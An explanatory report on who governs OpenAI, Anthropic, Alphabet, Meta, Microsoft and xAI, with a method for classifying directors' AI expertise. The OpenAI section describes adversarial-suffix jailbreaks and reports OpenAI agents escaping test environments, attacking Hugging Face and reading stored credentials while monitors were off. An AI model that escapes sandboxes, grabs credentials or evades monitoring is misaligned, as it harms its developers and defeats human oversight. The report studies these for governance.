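# Who sits on the boards of frontier AI developers, and what they know: OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

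## Who has authority over safety decisions at the six companies?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are frontier AI developers, meaning they train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude. Alphabet owns Google, which sells its models under the name Gemini. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft trains its own models and sells access to OpenAI's. Elon Musk launched xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023, and his rocket company, SpaceX, now owns it.

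Executives and engineers make most safety decisions at these companies. They choose the tests a model must pass, set its release date and decide whether to halt a training run that has gone wrong. A small board of directors, most of whom have other jobs, oversees them, and OpenAI and Anthropic each have another body with power over the board. What these overseers know can change a safety decision only if they have the power to act on it, and that power varies greatly between companies.

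### What directors can do, and what they owe

A company's directors appoint its chief executive, approve its largest transactions and answer for its conduct. Their strongest tool is the power to dismiss the chief executive. Wang and Binnie (2026) reported for Reuters in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* that boards typically keep this formal authority even where a founder has most of the votes. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told them that such a founder relies on the power to replace the board. Finding out who could stop a dangerous release therefore requires knowing who sits on the board and who elects it.

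Directors owe the company legal duties of care and loyalty. Care means reading board papers, asking questions and deliberating before a decision, while loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of their own. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of OpenAI Group and Anthropic, treat oversight as part of loyalty, so directors must try in good faith to set up a way to learn about the most serious risks in the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of an ice-cream maker after a fatal listeria outbreak because he had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors need not be experts and may rely on what managers and advisers tell them, so these duties do not ensure that they can judge that information well.

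OpenAI Group and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, gives the purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". Under Delaware law, only stockholders above a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so a member of the public harmed by an AI system could not take the directors to court for striking the balance badly.

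An executive director also works in management, as Musk and SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, do. An independent director has no management job and no material tie to the company under the stock exchange's rules. Nasdaq, where all the listed companies here trade, normally requires most of a board's members to be independent. These rules do not test whether a director will stand up to a chief executive. An observer may attend board meetings and speak but not vote; the investor Randy Glein was an observer at SpaceX from 2009 until he became a director in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At Anthropic, a trustee is a member of a separate trust who helps to choose the board but does not sit on it.

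Nasdaq relaxes its independence rules for controlled companies, in which a single holder or group elects most of the directors. Anthropic and SpaceX both describe themselves as controlled companies.

### OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Trust

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and a nonprofit still controls who sits on its board. OpenAI completed a recapitalisation in October 2025, which turned its business into OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them. The Foundation's own directors choose their successors, and no outside shareholder elects them.

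State attorneys general, who supervise charities, provide an outside check. An expert told Fortune (2026) in June that it mattered little that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and security, and the Foundation keeps a veto on those subjects. He was more worried that the structure might make it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price, in which case he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. The veto depends on that agreement, so changing it could weaken the veto.

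The OpenAI Foundation's directors also have a financial incentive to consider when using their safety veto over OpenAI. Most of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in the company, so a veto that delayed an important product would cost the Foundation money it could use for grants. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, wrote as chair of the Foundation's board that the recapitalisation had opened the way to significant resources, and that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, some of it in independent testing of AI models.

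Anthropic tried to avoid this conflict by giving the power to people without a financial stake. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and Anthropic writes that it designed the Trust to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no claim on profits but lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, as time passed and the company reached fundraising milestones. By the time Anthropic's shares began trading, the Trust elected four of seven, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching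 $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

The trustees also receive advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business, and they advise the board and the company's leaders. If they objected to a safety decision, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new directors could then replace the chief executive. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees elected their own successors, and a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has since rewritten its charter for the public offering, and in its registration statement it says only that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the board's majority.

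Anthropic's seven co-founders hold the rest of the control through Founder LLC, a company they jointly own. Its single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to the Financial Express. Buyers of ordinary Class A shares together have the other 49.9%. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote on a few limited matters, and strategic business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no ordinary votes. Amazon and Google each owned a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, but neither could outvote the founders or the Trust.

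Two of Anthropic's founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair, sit on the board that oversees their own work. Reuters reported, in an article carried by KSL, that Anthropic is using its controlled-company exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating and governance committee, which at most listed companies consists only of independent directors. Most of the board is still independent by Nasdaq's definition, as are all members of the audit and compensation committees.

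The founders have also arranged for the board to divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists. A hostile buyer, or ordinary shareholders with a fair complaint about safety, would then need more than one election to take over the board.

### Founders' votes at Alphabet and Meta, scattered votes at Microsoft

Alphabet and Meta have no foundation or trust above their boards. Their founders control them through supervoting shares, which Google and Facebook both created before going public (Mint, *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*). An ordinary Class A share has one vote and a founder's Class B share has ten. Alphabet also has Class C shares with no vote. Facebook's early investors received supervoting shares too, and Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes grew as they sold. According to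 the companies' 2025 proxy statements to shareholders, Zuckerberg alone held more than half of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held more than half at Alphabet. The exact percentages change slightly each year.

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answers to a board that other people can replace, so Page and Brin could in principle back the directors against him. At Meta, Zuckerberg is chief executive and also controls the election of directors. The directors could formally dismiss him over a safety dispute, but he could then vote them out. Their influence on him depends mostly on persuasion and on the embarrassment that a public resignation would cause.

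Microsoft has one class of voting shares and no controlling shareholder. Its largest shareholders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, each with a small fraction of the votes. All its directors stand for election every year. It is the only one of the six companies where outside shareholders could replace the whole board against the wishes of founders, trustees or a parent body. To do so, they would need a majority drawn from thousands of institutions and millions of individuals, and big fund managers rarely lead such campaigns. Microsoft's board probably has more day-to-day freedom than the other five, since no one person can punish it for disagreeing with management.

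### How xAI came to answer to SpaceX's board

Musk became chief executive of xAI in March 2023. On 28 March 2025 xAI acquired X Holdings, the owner of the social network X, formerly Twitter. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI. SpaceX accounted for both deals as transactions between entities under common control, meaning that Musk controlled both companies in each deal. The SpaceX board is now responsible for Grok as well as for rockets and satellite internet. In its June 2026 filing, SpaceX listed eight people who would be directors after its public offering, two of whom had joined in February 2026.

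These eight directors have less power over their chief executive, Elon Musk, than the directors of the other companies have over theirs. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five of the eight. Musk held 93.6% of the Class B shares and 85.1% of all votes before the public offering. The offering barely changed this because it consisted of about 556 million one-vote shares (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering*, 2026), less than 1% of the roughly 63 billion votes that already existed.

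The charter also allows only a majority of the Class B votes to remove Musk as director, chair or chief executive, so the other seven directors cannot dismiss him even if they all agree. Bebchuk told Reuters that such a provision is "not common". By contrast, Musk had told investors that he wanted enough control of Tesla, his electric-car company, to steer it but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

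Shareholders will also find it hard to hold SpaceX's directors to their duties in court. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas law allows it to bar suits by shareholders who together own less than 3% of the stock. At the offering's valuation of about $1.77 trillion, 3% is worth about $53 billion. An arbitration requirement stops smaller investors from joining in a class action. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Mint's reporters that SpaceX was closing off every possible avenue of shareholder influence. That slightly overstates it, because investors can still sell their shares and a very large fund could reach the threshold, but few people other than Musk could enforce the directors' duties to the company.

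### Which companies are listed

A listed company must publish a proxy statement with its directors' biographies and committee seats, but a private company can choose what to disclose about its board, so the public record on the six boards is uneven. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) confirms that SpaceX went public in June 2026. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. OpenAI was still private, with an offering expected, when Fortune wrote about it in June 2026. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been public for many years.

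| Company | Overseeing bodies | Who can remove the directors | Are the shares listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Board of OpenAI Group PBC; board of the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation can replace OpenAI Group's directors; the Foundation's directors choose their own successors | No, as of June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Board of directors; Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Trust elects and removes four of seven; Founder LLC has 50.1% of the votes that fill the other three seats | Yes, on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 |
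| Alphabet | Board of directors | Shareholders, among whom Page and Brin together have most of the votes | Yes |
| Meta | Board of directors | Shareholders, among whom Zuckerberg has most of the votes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Board of directors | Shareholders, none of whom has a controlling stake | Yes |
| xAI | SpaceX's board of directors | Musk, through his Class B shares, which also protect his own seat | Yes, through SpaceX, since June 2026 |

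## How can a director's expertise be classified and counted?

US securities rules require a listed company to explain in its proxy statement which experience or skills led it to conclude that each nominee should be a director. Companies choose the wording themselves, and they are recommending the people they describe. A proxy statement is therefore a good source for a director's past jobs but a poor one for how much the director knows about artificial intelligence.

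### What the companies' own labels cover

Many proxy statements contain a skills matrix, a table that marks which skills each director has. Directors often report their own skills in a questionnaire, and usually nobody outside the company checks their answers. Each company also chooses which skills to list, so the tables are not directly comparable.

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) has five categories for directors' expertise: technology and innovation, finance, global business, nonprofit board service, and leadership. None is specific to AI, safety or security. The technology category includes "experience in technology-related businesses, academic and research institutions", which would cover both a professor who trains neural networks and someone who had sold accounting software. Robin Washington, the president and chief operating and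 financial officer of the software company Salesforce, fits this category, as does Frances Arnold, a professor of chemical engineering at the California Institute of Technology. Both have knowledge useful to Alphabet, but the category is too broad to show whether either could follow an argument about how a model was tested.

Alphabet's biographies are more specific about jobs than about skills. Alphabet credits both founders and its chief executive with the same "in-depth knowledge of the technology sector". In 2026 the directors recommended a vote against a shareholder proposal on the board's oversight of AI, arguing in part that the board had "unparalleled technical and scientific depth". That may be true, but shareholders can't check it from the five categories.

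Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) groups its nominees' qualifications under distinguished leadership, CEO insights, global reach, industry experience and governance expertise. Industry experience covers technology, finance, consumer goods and infrastructure, so it is even wider than Alphabet's technology category. Both companies list leadership and international business, but only Alphabet lists nonprofit service and only Meta lists governance. A reader could not use either list to count the people who understand AI.

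Companies' descriptions of their directors' expertise can be hard to compare, as the brothers Patrick and John Collison show. They founded the payments company Stripe in 2010 and still run it as chief executive and president, respectively. Patrick joined Meta's board in 2025, and Microsoft nominated John to its own in October 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*). Meta credits Patrick with experience in business, technology and product development, and with understanding how a founder-led company works. Microsoft credits John with deep technology expertise and experience as an entrepreneur and manager, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella*. The difference between "experience" and "deep expertise" may reflect a difference between the brothers, but it could just as easily come from the two companies'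 drafting habits. Neither description shows whether either man has worked on machine learning.

Finance is the one field where US rules define an expert. Under rules that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a company must disclose whether its audit committee has a "financial expert", and the rules list what such a person must understand and how they could have learned it. Alphabet marks its financial experts in its table of committees. The Securities and Exchange Commission proposed in 2022 that companies also disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise, but it dropped the requirement from its final rules in 2023. No equivalent definition exists for AI, so companies and researchers who count experts must each write their own.

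### How the definition changes the count

Outside counts of AI expertise on boards depend heavily on what counts as evidence. The accounting firm EY reported in 2025 that 44% of the Fortune 100 companies it reviewed mentioned AI when describing their directors' qualifications, up from 26% a year earlier. Because EY counted mentions, the increase could have come from companies recruiting directors who know about AI or from companies rewriting the biographies of directors they already had.

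MIT's Center for Information Systems Research required more than a mention. In 2025 it found that roughly a quarter of large US-listed companies had at least three directors who understood how digital technology and AI would change business. Its sample was broader than EY's, so the definition alone does not explain the lower share. The test was also about business strategy, so a retail executive who had moved a chain of shops online could pass it without having worked with the people who build AI models.

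The number of Meta's director nominees with relevant expertise depends on the definition. Meta nominated twelve directors in 2026, and its proxy statement mentions a background in technology for six of them: Peggy Alford, Marc Andreessen, Patrick Collison, Andrew Houston, Charles Songhurst and Tony Xu. Three nominees studied computer science at university: Andreessen, Houston and Mark Zuckerberg. Meta names AI among the experience of only one nominee, Songhurst.

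Zuckerberg is missing from the first list because Meta justifies his seat by his role as founder, chief executive and controlling shareholder, and does not mention technology. Songhurst, the only nominee whom Meta credits with AI experience, has a degree in politics, philosophy and economics, worked in corporate strategy at Microsoft and has been a technology investor since 2013. He may know a good deal about the AI industry, but none of the jobs that Meta lists for him is in research or engineering. None of the three definitions considers whether a person has done this kind of work, which matters most for judging a safety decision.

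### One rule for all six companies

The comparison therefore starts from directors' careers and ignores the companies' labels. Its five fields are machine learning, AI safety, security, policy and business. Machine learning means building systems that learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. AI safety is the study and management of the risk that AI systems cause serious harm, including through misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

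Each director has one of three levels of expertise in each field. "Direct" means the person did the work as a main job. "Adjacent" means the person supervised it or worked beside it. "None shown" means the public record shows neither, though the person may still know something about the field.

| Field | Direct experience | Adjacent experience |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Built, trained or researched machine-learning systems | Ran a company or team that built them, or worked closely with its engineers |
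| AI safety | Researched, evaluated or managed the risk of serious harm from AI | Led an organisation whose staff did this work |
| Security | Worked in cybersecurity, intelligence or the defence of sensitive systems | Supervised a security team among other duties |
| Policy | Worked in government, regulation, law or public-policy research | Handled a company's dealings with governments |
| Business | Led, financed or audited companies | Ran a large institution that is not a company, such as a university |

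One director can score in several fields. Someone who trained neural networks, founded a company and later advised a government would have direct experience in machine learning, business and policy. So the totals for the five fields can add up to more than the number of people on a board.

Every count comes in two versions, one for all members and one for independent members with a vote. The first measures the knowledge on the whole board, and the second measures how much of it is held by voting members who do not work for the chief executive. The two can differ widely. In their latest proxy statements, Alphabet describes seven of its ten nominees as independent and Meta eleven of twelve. Microsoft described eleven of its twelve as independent in 2025. At Alphabet, the second count leaves out Page, Brin and Pichai, who between them founded and ran the company.

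A few fixed rules ensure that the same career gets the same level at every company. A seat on the board being classified does not count as experience, because otherwise every OpenAI director would gain adjacent experience in machine learning on the day of appointment. Investing in AI companies counts as business experience, and as adjacent experience in machine learning only if the record also shows close work with the engineers. A doctorate in machine learning counts as direct experience because it involves years of full-time research, but a first degree in computer science does not. Old work counts in full and is listed with its dates so that readers can discount it themselves.

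Security experience and policy experience are easy to confuse because "national security" covers both. An ambassador or a White House adviser on national security has policy experience. A person who ran an intelligence agency or defended a government's networks has security experience and may also have policy experience.

Machine learning and AI safety also need separate categories. Most researchers who make models more capable have never had the job of finding out how those models could cause serious harm, so a career in machine learning does not automatically count as safety expertise. A chief executive whose company has a safety team counts as having adjacent experience, unless the record shows that he or she did safety work as a main job.

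When the evidence could support either of two levels, the lower one applies. This probably understates what some directors know, but using the higher level would favor directors with the most generous biographies, and companies already have an incentive to write generous ones.

Independence also raises borderline cases. For a listed company, the comparison accepts the board's own finding under the stock exchange's rules. Microsoft's board judged John Collison independent after considering Microsoft's ordinary business with Stripe, which runs the payment system for Copilot Checkout, a feature that lets people buy from shops inside Microsoft's AI assistant. To dispute that finding, an outsider would need to know how much the contracts are worth to each side. No exchange rule covers a private company such as OpenAI or the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the comparison applies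 the same test to them using the public record. It counts Anthropic's trustees separately because they are not directors.

### An invented board of seven

Suppose an AI developer has the seven board members below, one of whom is a non-voting observer. The company publishes a skills matrix and ticks the "technology and AI" column for everyone except the retired ambassador.

| Member | Company's tick | Machine learning under the rule | Independent, with a vote |
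|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, once a neural-network researcher | Yes | Direct | No, an executive |
| University professor of machine learning | Yes | Direct | Yes |
| Former machine-learning engineer, now at the largest investor | Yes | Direct | No, an observer |
| Chief executive of an online shop with its own machine-learning team | Yes | Adjacent | Yes |
| Venture capitalist with stakes in AI companies | Yes | None shown | Yes |
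| Former finance chief of a software company | Yes | None shown | Yes |
| Retired ambassador | No | None shown | Yes |

The company can report that six of its seven board members (86%) have expertise in technology and AI. Under the rule, three of the seven have direct experience in machine learning (the chief executive, the observer and the professor). The second count includes only independent members with a vote, which leaves the professor as one of five (20%). Each of the company's six ticks is defensible if "technology and AI" means having worked in or near the technology industry.

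Five of the same seven people have direct business experience, including three of the five independent voting members. Only the ambassador has direct policy experience. None of the seven has a record in AI safety or security, which the company's matrix doesn't show because it puts all technical expertise in one column.

A single consulting contract can change the result of the last step of the count. Nasdaq does not treat a director as independent if the company has paid that person more than $120,000, apart from board fees, in any twelve months of the past three years. If the professor had a contract above that limit, the number of independent voting members with direct experience would fall from one to zero, even though the professor would have the same knowledge and still have a vote. The second count therefore depends on a person's position as well as their knowledge, and a low figure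 can mean either that a board lacks experts or that its experts work for the company.

### What a career record misses

Directors can learn things that their biographies don't mention. Alphabet runs orientation and continuing-education programmes for its directors, and a diligent one could spend a year reading research papers and questioning engineers. The rule would still record "none shown". It also favours people whose work is public, such as machine-learning researchers who publish papers, over people such as intelligence officers, who may be unable to describe the most relevant parts of their jobs. Because OpenAI is a private company, some of an apparent gap in its board's expertise could also be due to limited disclosure.

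A director's career is also weak evidence of their judgement. The professor on the invented board might defer to a chief executive whose research she admires, while the former finance chief, after years of reading audits, might notice that a safety report leaves out a test included in the previous one. Direct experience makes a director more likely to understand a technical answer, but it does not show that they will ask for one or vote against management after hearing it.

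Two careful readers can disagree about the same career, and a high rate of agreement can hide this. Imagine that each of them classifies the same 20 directors, and that each finds four with direct machine-learning experience, but only two names appear on both lists. They agree about 16 people out of 20, or 80%. Much of that agreement is luck, because most directors have no such experience and both readers say so most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

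κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each reader marks a fifth of the directors as experts, so they would agree by chance on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 of them. They agree on 0.80, which gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They mostly agree on who is not an expert, but often disagree about the few directors who determine the result.

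For this reason, each level of expertise needs to appear next to the job it is based on, so that readers who disagree with a classification can change the count. A one-person difference between two boards could easily come from a single borderline decision, so it is too small to justify ranking the companies.

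## What do the people who oversee OpenAI know?

Eleven people sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Nine of them also make up the board of OpenAI Group, the company that the Foundation controls. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are non-voting observers on the Group's board. They are the only Foundation board members who have worked in machine learning or AI safety as their main job.

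In June 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Sam Altman (OpenAI's chief executive), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. On 21 July the Foundation appointed two bank chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. In September it added Christiano to its own board. *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, still described him as a Foundation director in mid-November, and no later change seems to have been reported by early December.

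### Eleven careers under one rule

The career facts below come mainly from the Foundation's announcements and from Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a set of profiles written with AI assistance. A dash means "none shown".

| Member | Career evidence | Machine learning | AI safety | Security | Policy | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce; runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models | Adjacent | – | – | – | Direct |
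| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive; testified to the US Senate on AI regulation in 2023 | Adjacent | Adjacent | – | Adjacent | Direct |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs the question-and-answer site Quora and its chatbot platform, Poe; former chief technology officer of Facebook | Adjacent | – | – | – | Direct |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Oncologist; led cancer-drug development at Genentech, then ran UC San Francisco and the Gates Foundation | – | – | – | Adjacent | Adjacent |
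| Paul Nakasone | Retired general; led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command | – | – | Direct | Direct | Adjacent |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Credit Suisse banker; founded Global Infrastructure Partners; practised law in the early 1980s | – | – | – | Direct | Direct |
| Nicole Seligman | Litigator; general counsel of Sony and later president of its American company; managed the fallout of the 2014 Sony Pictures hack | – | – | Adjacent | Direct | Direct |
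| David Vélez | Founded and runs the digital bank Nubank; former partner at the investor Sequoia Capital | – | – | – | – | Direct |
| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY; former chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs; advises Singapore's financial regulator | – | – | – | Adjacent | Direct |
| Zico Kolter, observer at OpenAI Group | Heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department; studies robustness | Direct | Direct | Adjacent | – | – |
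| Paul Christiano, observer at OpenAI Group | Led alignment research at OpenAI; evaluated AI models for the US government | Direct | Direct | Adjacent | Direct | – |

Several of these levels are close calls. Ogunlesi counts as having direct policy experience only because the rule treats law as policy and gives old work full weight. He clerked for a Supreme Court justice and practised law for a few years before he became a banker. Desmond-Hellmann's policy level reflects her work on cancer drugs, which need regulators' approval. Every chief executive is ultimately responsible for a security team, so people get credit in the security column only if their record shows specific work on security.

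Vélez and Vince might deserve "adjacent" in machine learning, since both of their banks use AI and Vince has increased BNY's investment in it. But neither biography shows that he ran a team that built models rather than bought them, so both get the lower level. Changing either rating would not affect the main result, because no voting member of the company's board is close to "direct" in machine learning or AI safety.

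| Direct experience in | All Foundation directors (11) | Independent Foundation directors (10) | Independent voting directors of OpenAI Group (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Security | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Business | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The second and third columns treat everyone except Altman as independent. Under Nasdaq's test, a director who is an executive of another firm is not independent if either firm paid the other more than 5% of the recipient's annual revenue, or $200,000 if that is higher. Nubank and BNY are both customers of OpenAI, but neither probably provides more than 5% of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI has not published the contracts, so this judgement could be wrong.

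Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, uses a broader test. By its count, six of the ten people who were Foundation directors before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers, and Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.

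All six vote on the company's board, where only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman have no such tie by this test. The six include Altman, Taylor and D'Angelo, the only voting directors with any machine-learning experience. These ties don't show that anyone has voted badly, and a customer also has good reason to want safe products. But the voting directors best able to follow a technical argument about delaying a model also have businesses or investments that the delay could hurt.

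### Kolter, Christiano and Nakasone

Kolter's field is robustness, the study of whether a system still behaves correctly when its input is unusual or designed to fool it. A program that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel a copy in which every pixel has been changed by an amount too small to see. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter, describes a defence that makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them and returns the most common answer. The larger the majority for that answer, the larger the change to the image that is guaranteed, with high probability, not to alter the answer.

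Kolter later worked on attacks against chatbots. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou, Kolter and colleagues added strings of odd-looking characters to dangerous requests that models normally refused, and the models often complied. The researchers found the strings by automated search on freely available models, and some also worked on commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT. Someone who has done this work knows that a model can refuse every dangerous request in a standard test and still comply when someone is trying to break it.

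Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, whose remit he describes as "the entire swath of safety and security issues", according to Inside Philanthropy. Much less is public about how he uses his expertise there. Сизов reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (September 2026) that Kolter had not commented publicly on recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments. He may have pressed management hard in private, but outsiders cannot tell.

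Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots. People choose the better of two answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The weakness of this method is that the chatbot learns to earn high scores, which may not be the same as doing what people want.

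Christiano now regards a version of this weakness as a serious danger. Developers train AI agents to win as much reward as possible. According to Сизов, Christiano wrote in September that this could motivate agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks. Christiano thought the recent incidents had made the danger more than theoretical.

After leaving OpenAI, he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems aligned with human interests. He was also an early trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He then joined the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where he evaluated advanced models, including for capabilities that matter to national security. He is the only one of the eleven who has worked on AI safety inside both an AI developer and a government.

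Christiano was still a senior technical adviser at CAISI when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In a footnote to its announcement, the Foundation said that at CAISI he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. As worded, the recusals limit his government work but not his work for OpenAI's committee. The first prevents him from judging for the government a company that he helps to oversee. The second is broader, probably because an OpenAI director who tested Claude or Gemini for the government could see a competitor's unreleased model.

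The recusals also prevent one of CAISI's most experienced evaluators from evaluating models. Antena 3, citing his LinkedIn profile, described him in November as the Alignment Research Center's executive director and did not mention the government post, so it is unclear whether he still holds it.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was now a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His main concern is that AI systems could soon do AI research, so that each improvement would produce more and better automated researchers. OpenAI has predicted that full automation of AI research might be possible within 18 months, while Christiano's forecast ranges from several months to several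 years. He added that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behavior that outsiders can verify.

His doubts are also specific enough to prompt questions for management. In Toronto in November he said nobody had yet shown that two common methods of control work: using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and monitoring the reasoning that models write down before they act. OpenAI uses the second method, but Not For Private Gain quotes the company's admission that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations" in which its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A director who doubts that such monitoring works would probably also have asked where it was not in use.

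Nakasone led the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. At the same time he led Cyber Command, which carries out the military's operations in cyberspace, and he was its longest-serving head. His experience is most obviously useful for stopping a foreign government from stealing a model. In 2023 he announced an AI Security Center at the NSA to help protect AI systems from foreign adversaries. Under the rule, this experience counts as security, not AI safety.

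The Hugging Face attack shows how the two fields can overlap. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to the company's own research systems and read hundreds of stored credentials before and during the attack. Nakasone would recognize this problem, because defenders of secret networks have long had to plan for an intruder who is already inside. But his record does not show that he could judge why a model had behaved like an intruder or whether retraining would stop it. He is the only one of these three specialists with a vote on the company's board.

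### Why the two safety specialists only observe

Kolter and Christiano can vote on the Foundation's board and on its Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a model's release, but they have no vote on the board of OpenAI Group. That board can affect safety long before a finished model reaches the committee, for example through the budget or the targets it sets for management.

OpenAI has said more about why its boards overlap than about why some Foundation directors are not on both. It says it put the other Foundation directors on the company's board so that its mission and commercial success would advance together, and "to avoid fragmented governance". This makes some sense, because a wholly separate Foundation board would know less about the company's daily business, and executives could be caught between two boards that disagreed.

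The exception for Kolter comes from OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explained. The agreement bars the chair of the safety committee from the company's board. OpenAI also had a year from the October 2025 recapitalisation to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment appears to meet this requirement, about seven weeks before the deadline. Announcing his appointment, the OpenAI Foundation argued that people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" strengthened its governance.

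Kolter and Christiano sit only on the charity's board, so they have duties only to the charity, its mission and the public. Someone on both boards also has duties to a company with investors. The company's charter already requires its directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. A separate board would add little if everyone agreed on which issues those were.

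Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said publicly how it defines a safety decision. Suppose management wanted to postpone work on a monitoring system so engineers could finish a product. Christiano might see this as a safety decision, in which profit should play no part, while the nine people at the company who could vote on it might see an ordinary staffing decision.

People who sit only on the Foundation's board may also be harder to remove. Not For Private Gain's November 2025 update described the Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors as exclusive but its right to remove them as non-exclusive. Someone else, presumably the stockholders, can therefore remove the company's directors, but this power does not apply to people who sit only on the Foundation's board.

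Critics object mainly to the shared seats. Transformer called the two boards "virtually identical" and claimed that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman is some evidence against this claim, at least for the safety committee. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no pushback. But without knowing which models he meant or how long the delays lasted, outsiders can't tell whether the requests affected OpenAI much.

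The overlap would matter most if the Foundation had to overrule the company, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would be judging a board on which they also sit. If a simple majority is enough to replace a company director, Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine to vote with them. The agreements with the attorneys general require directors who serve on both boards to attend annual training on their duties to each, but this does not give the Foundation more independent votes.

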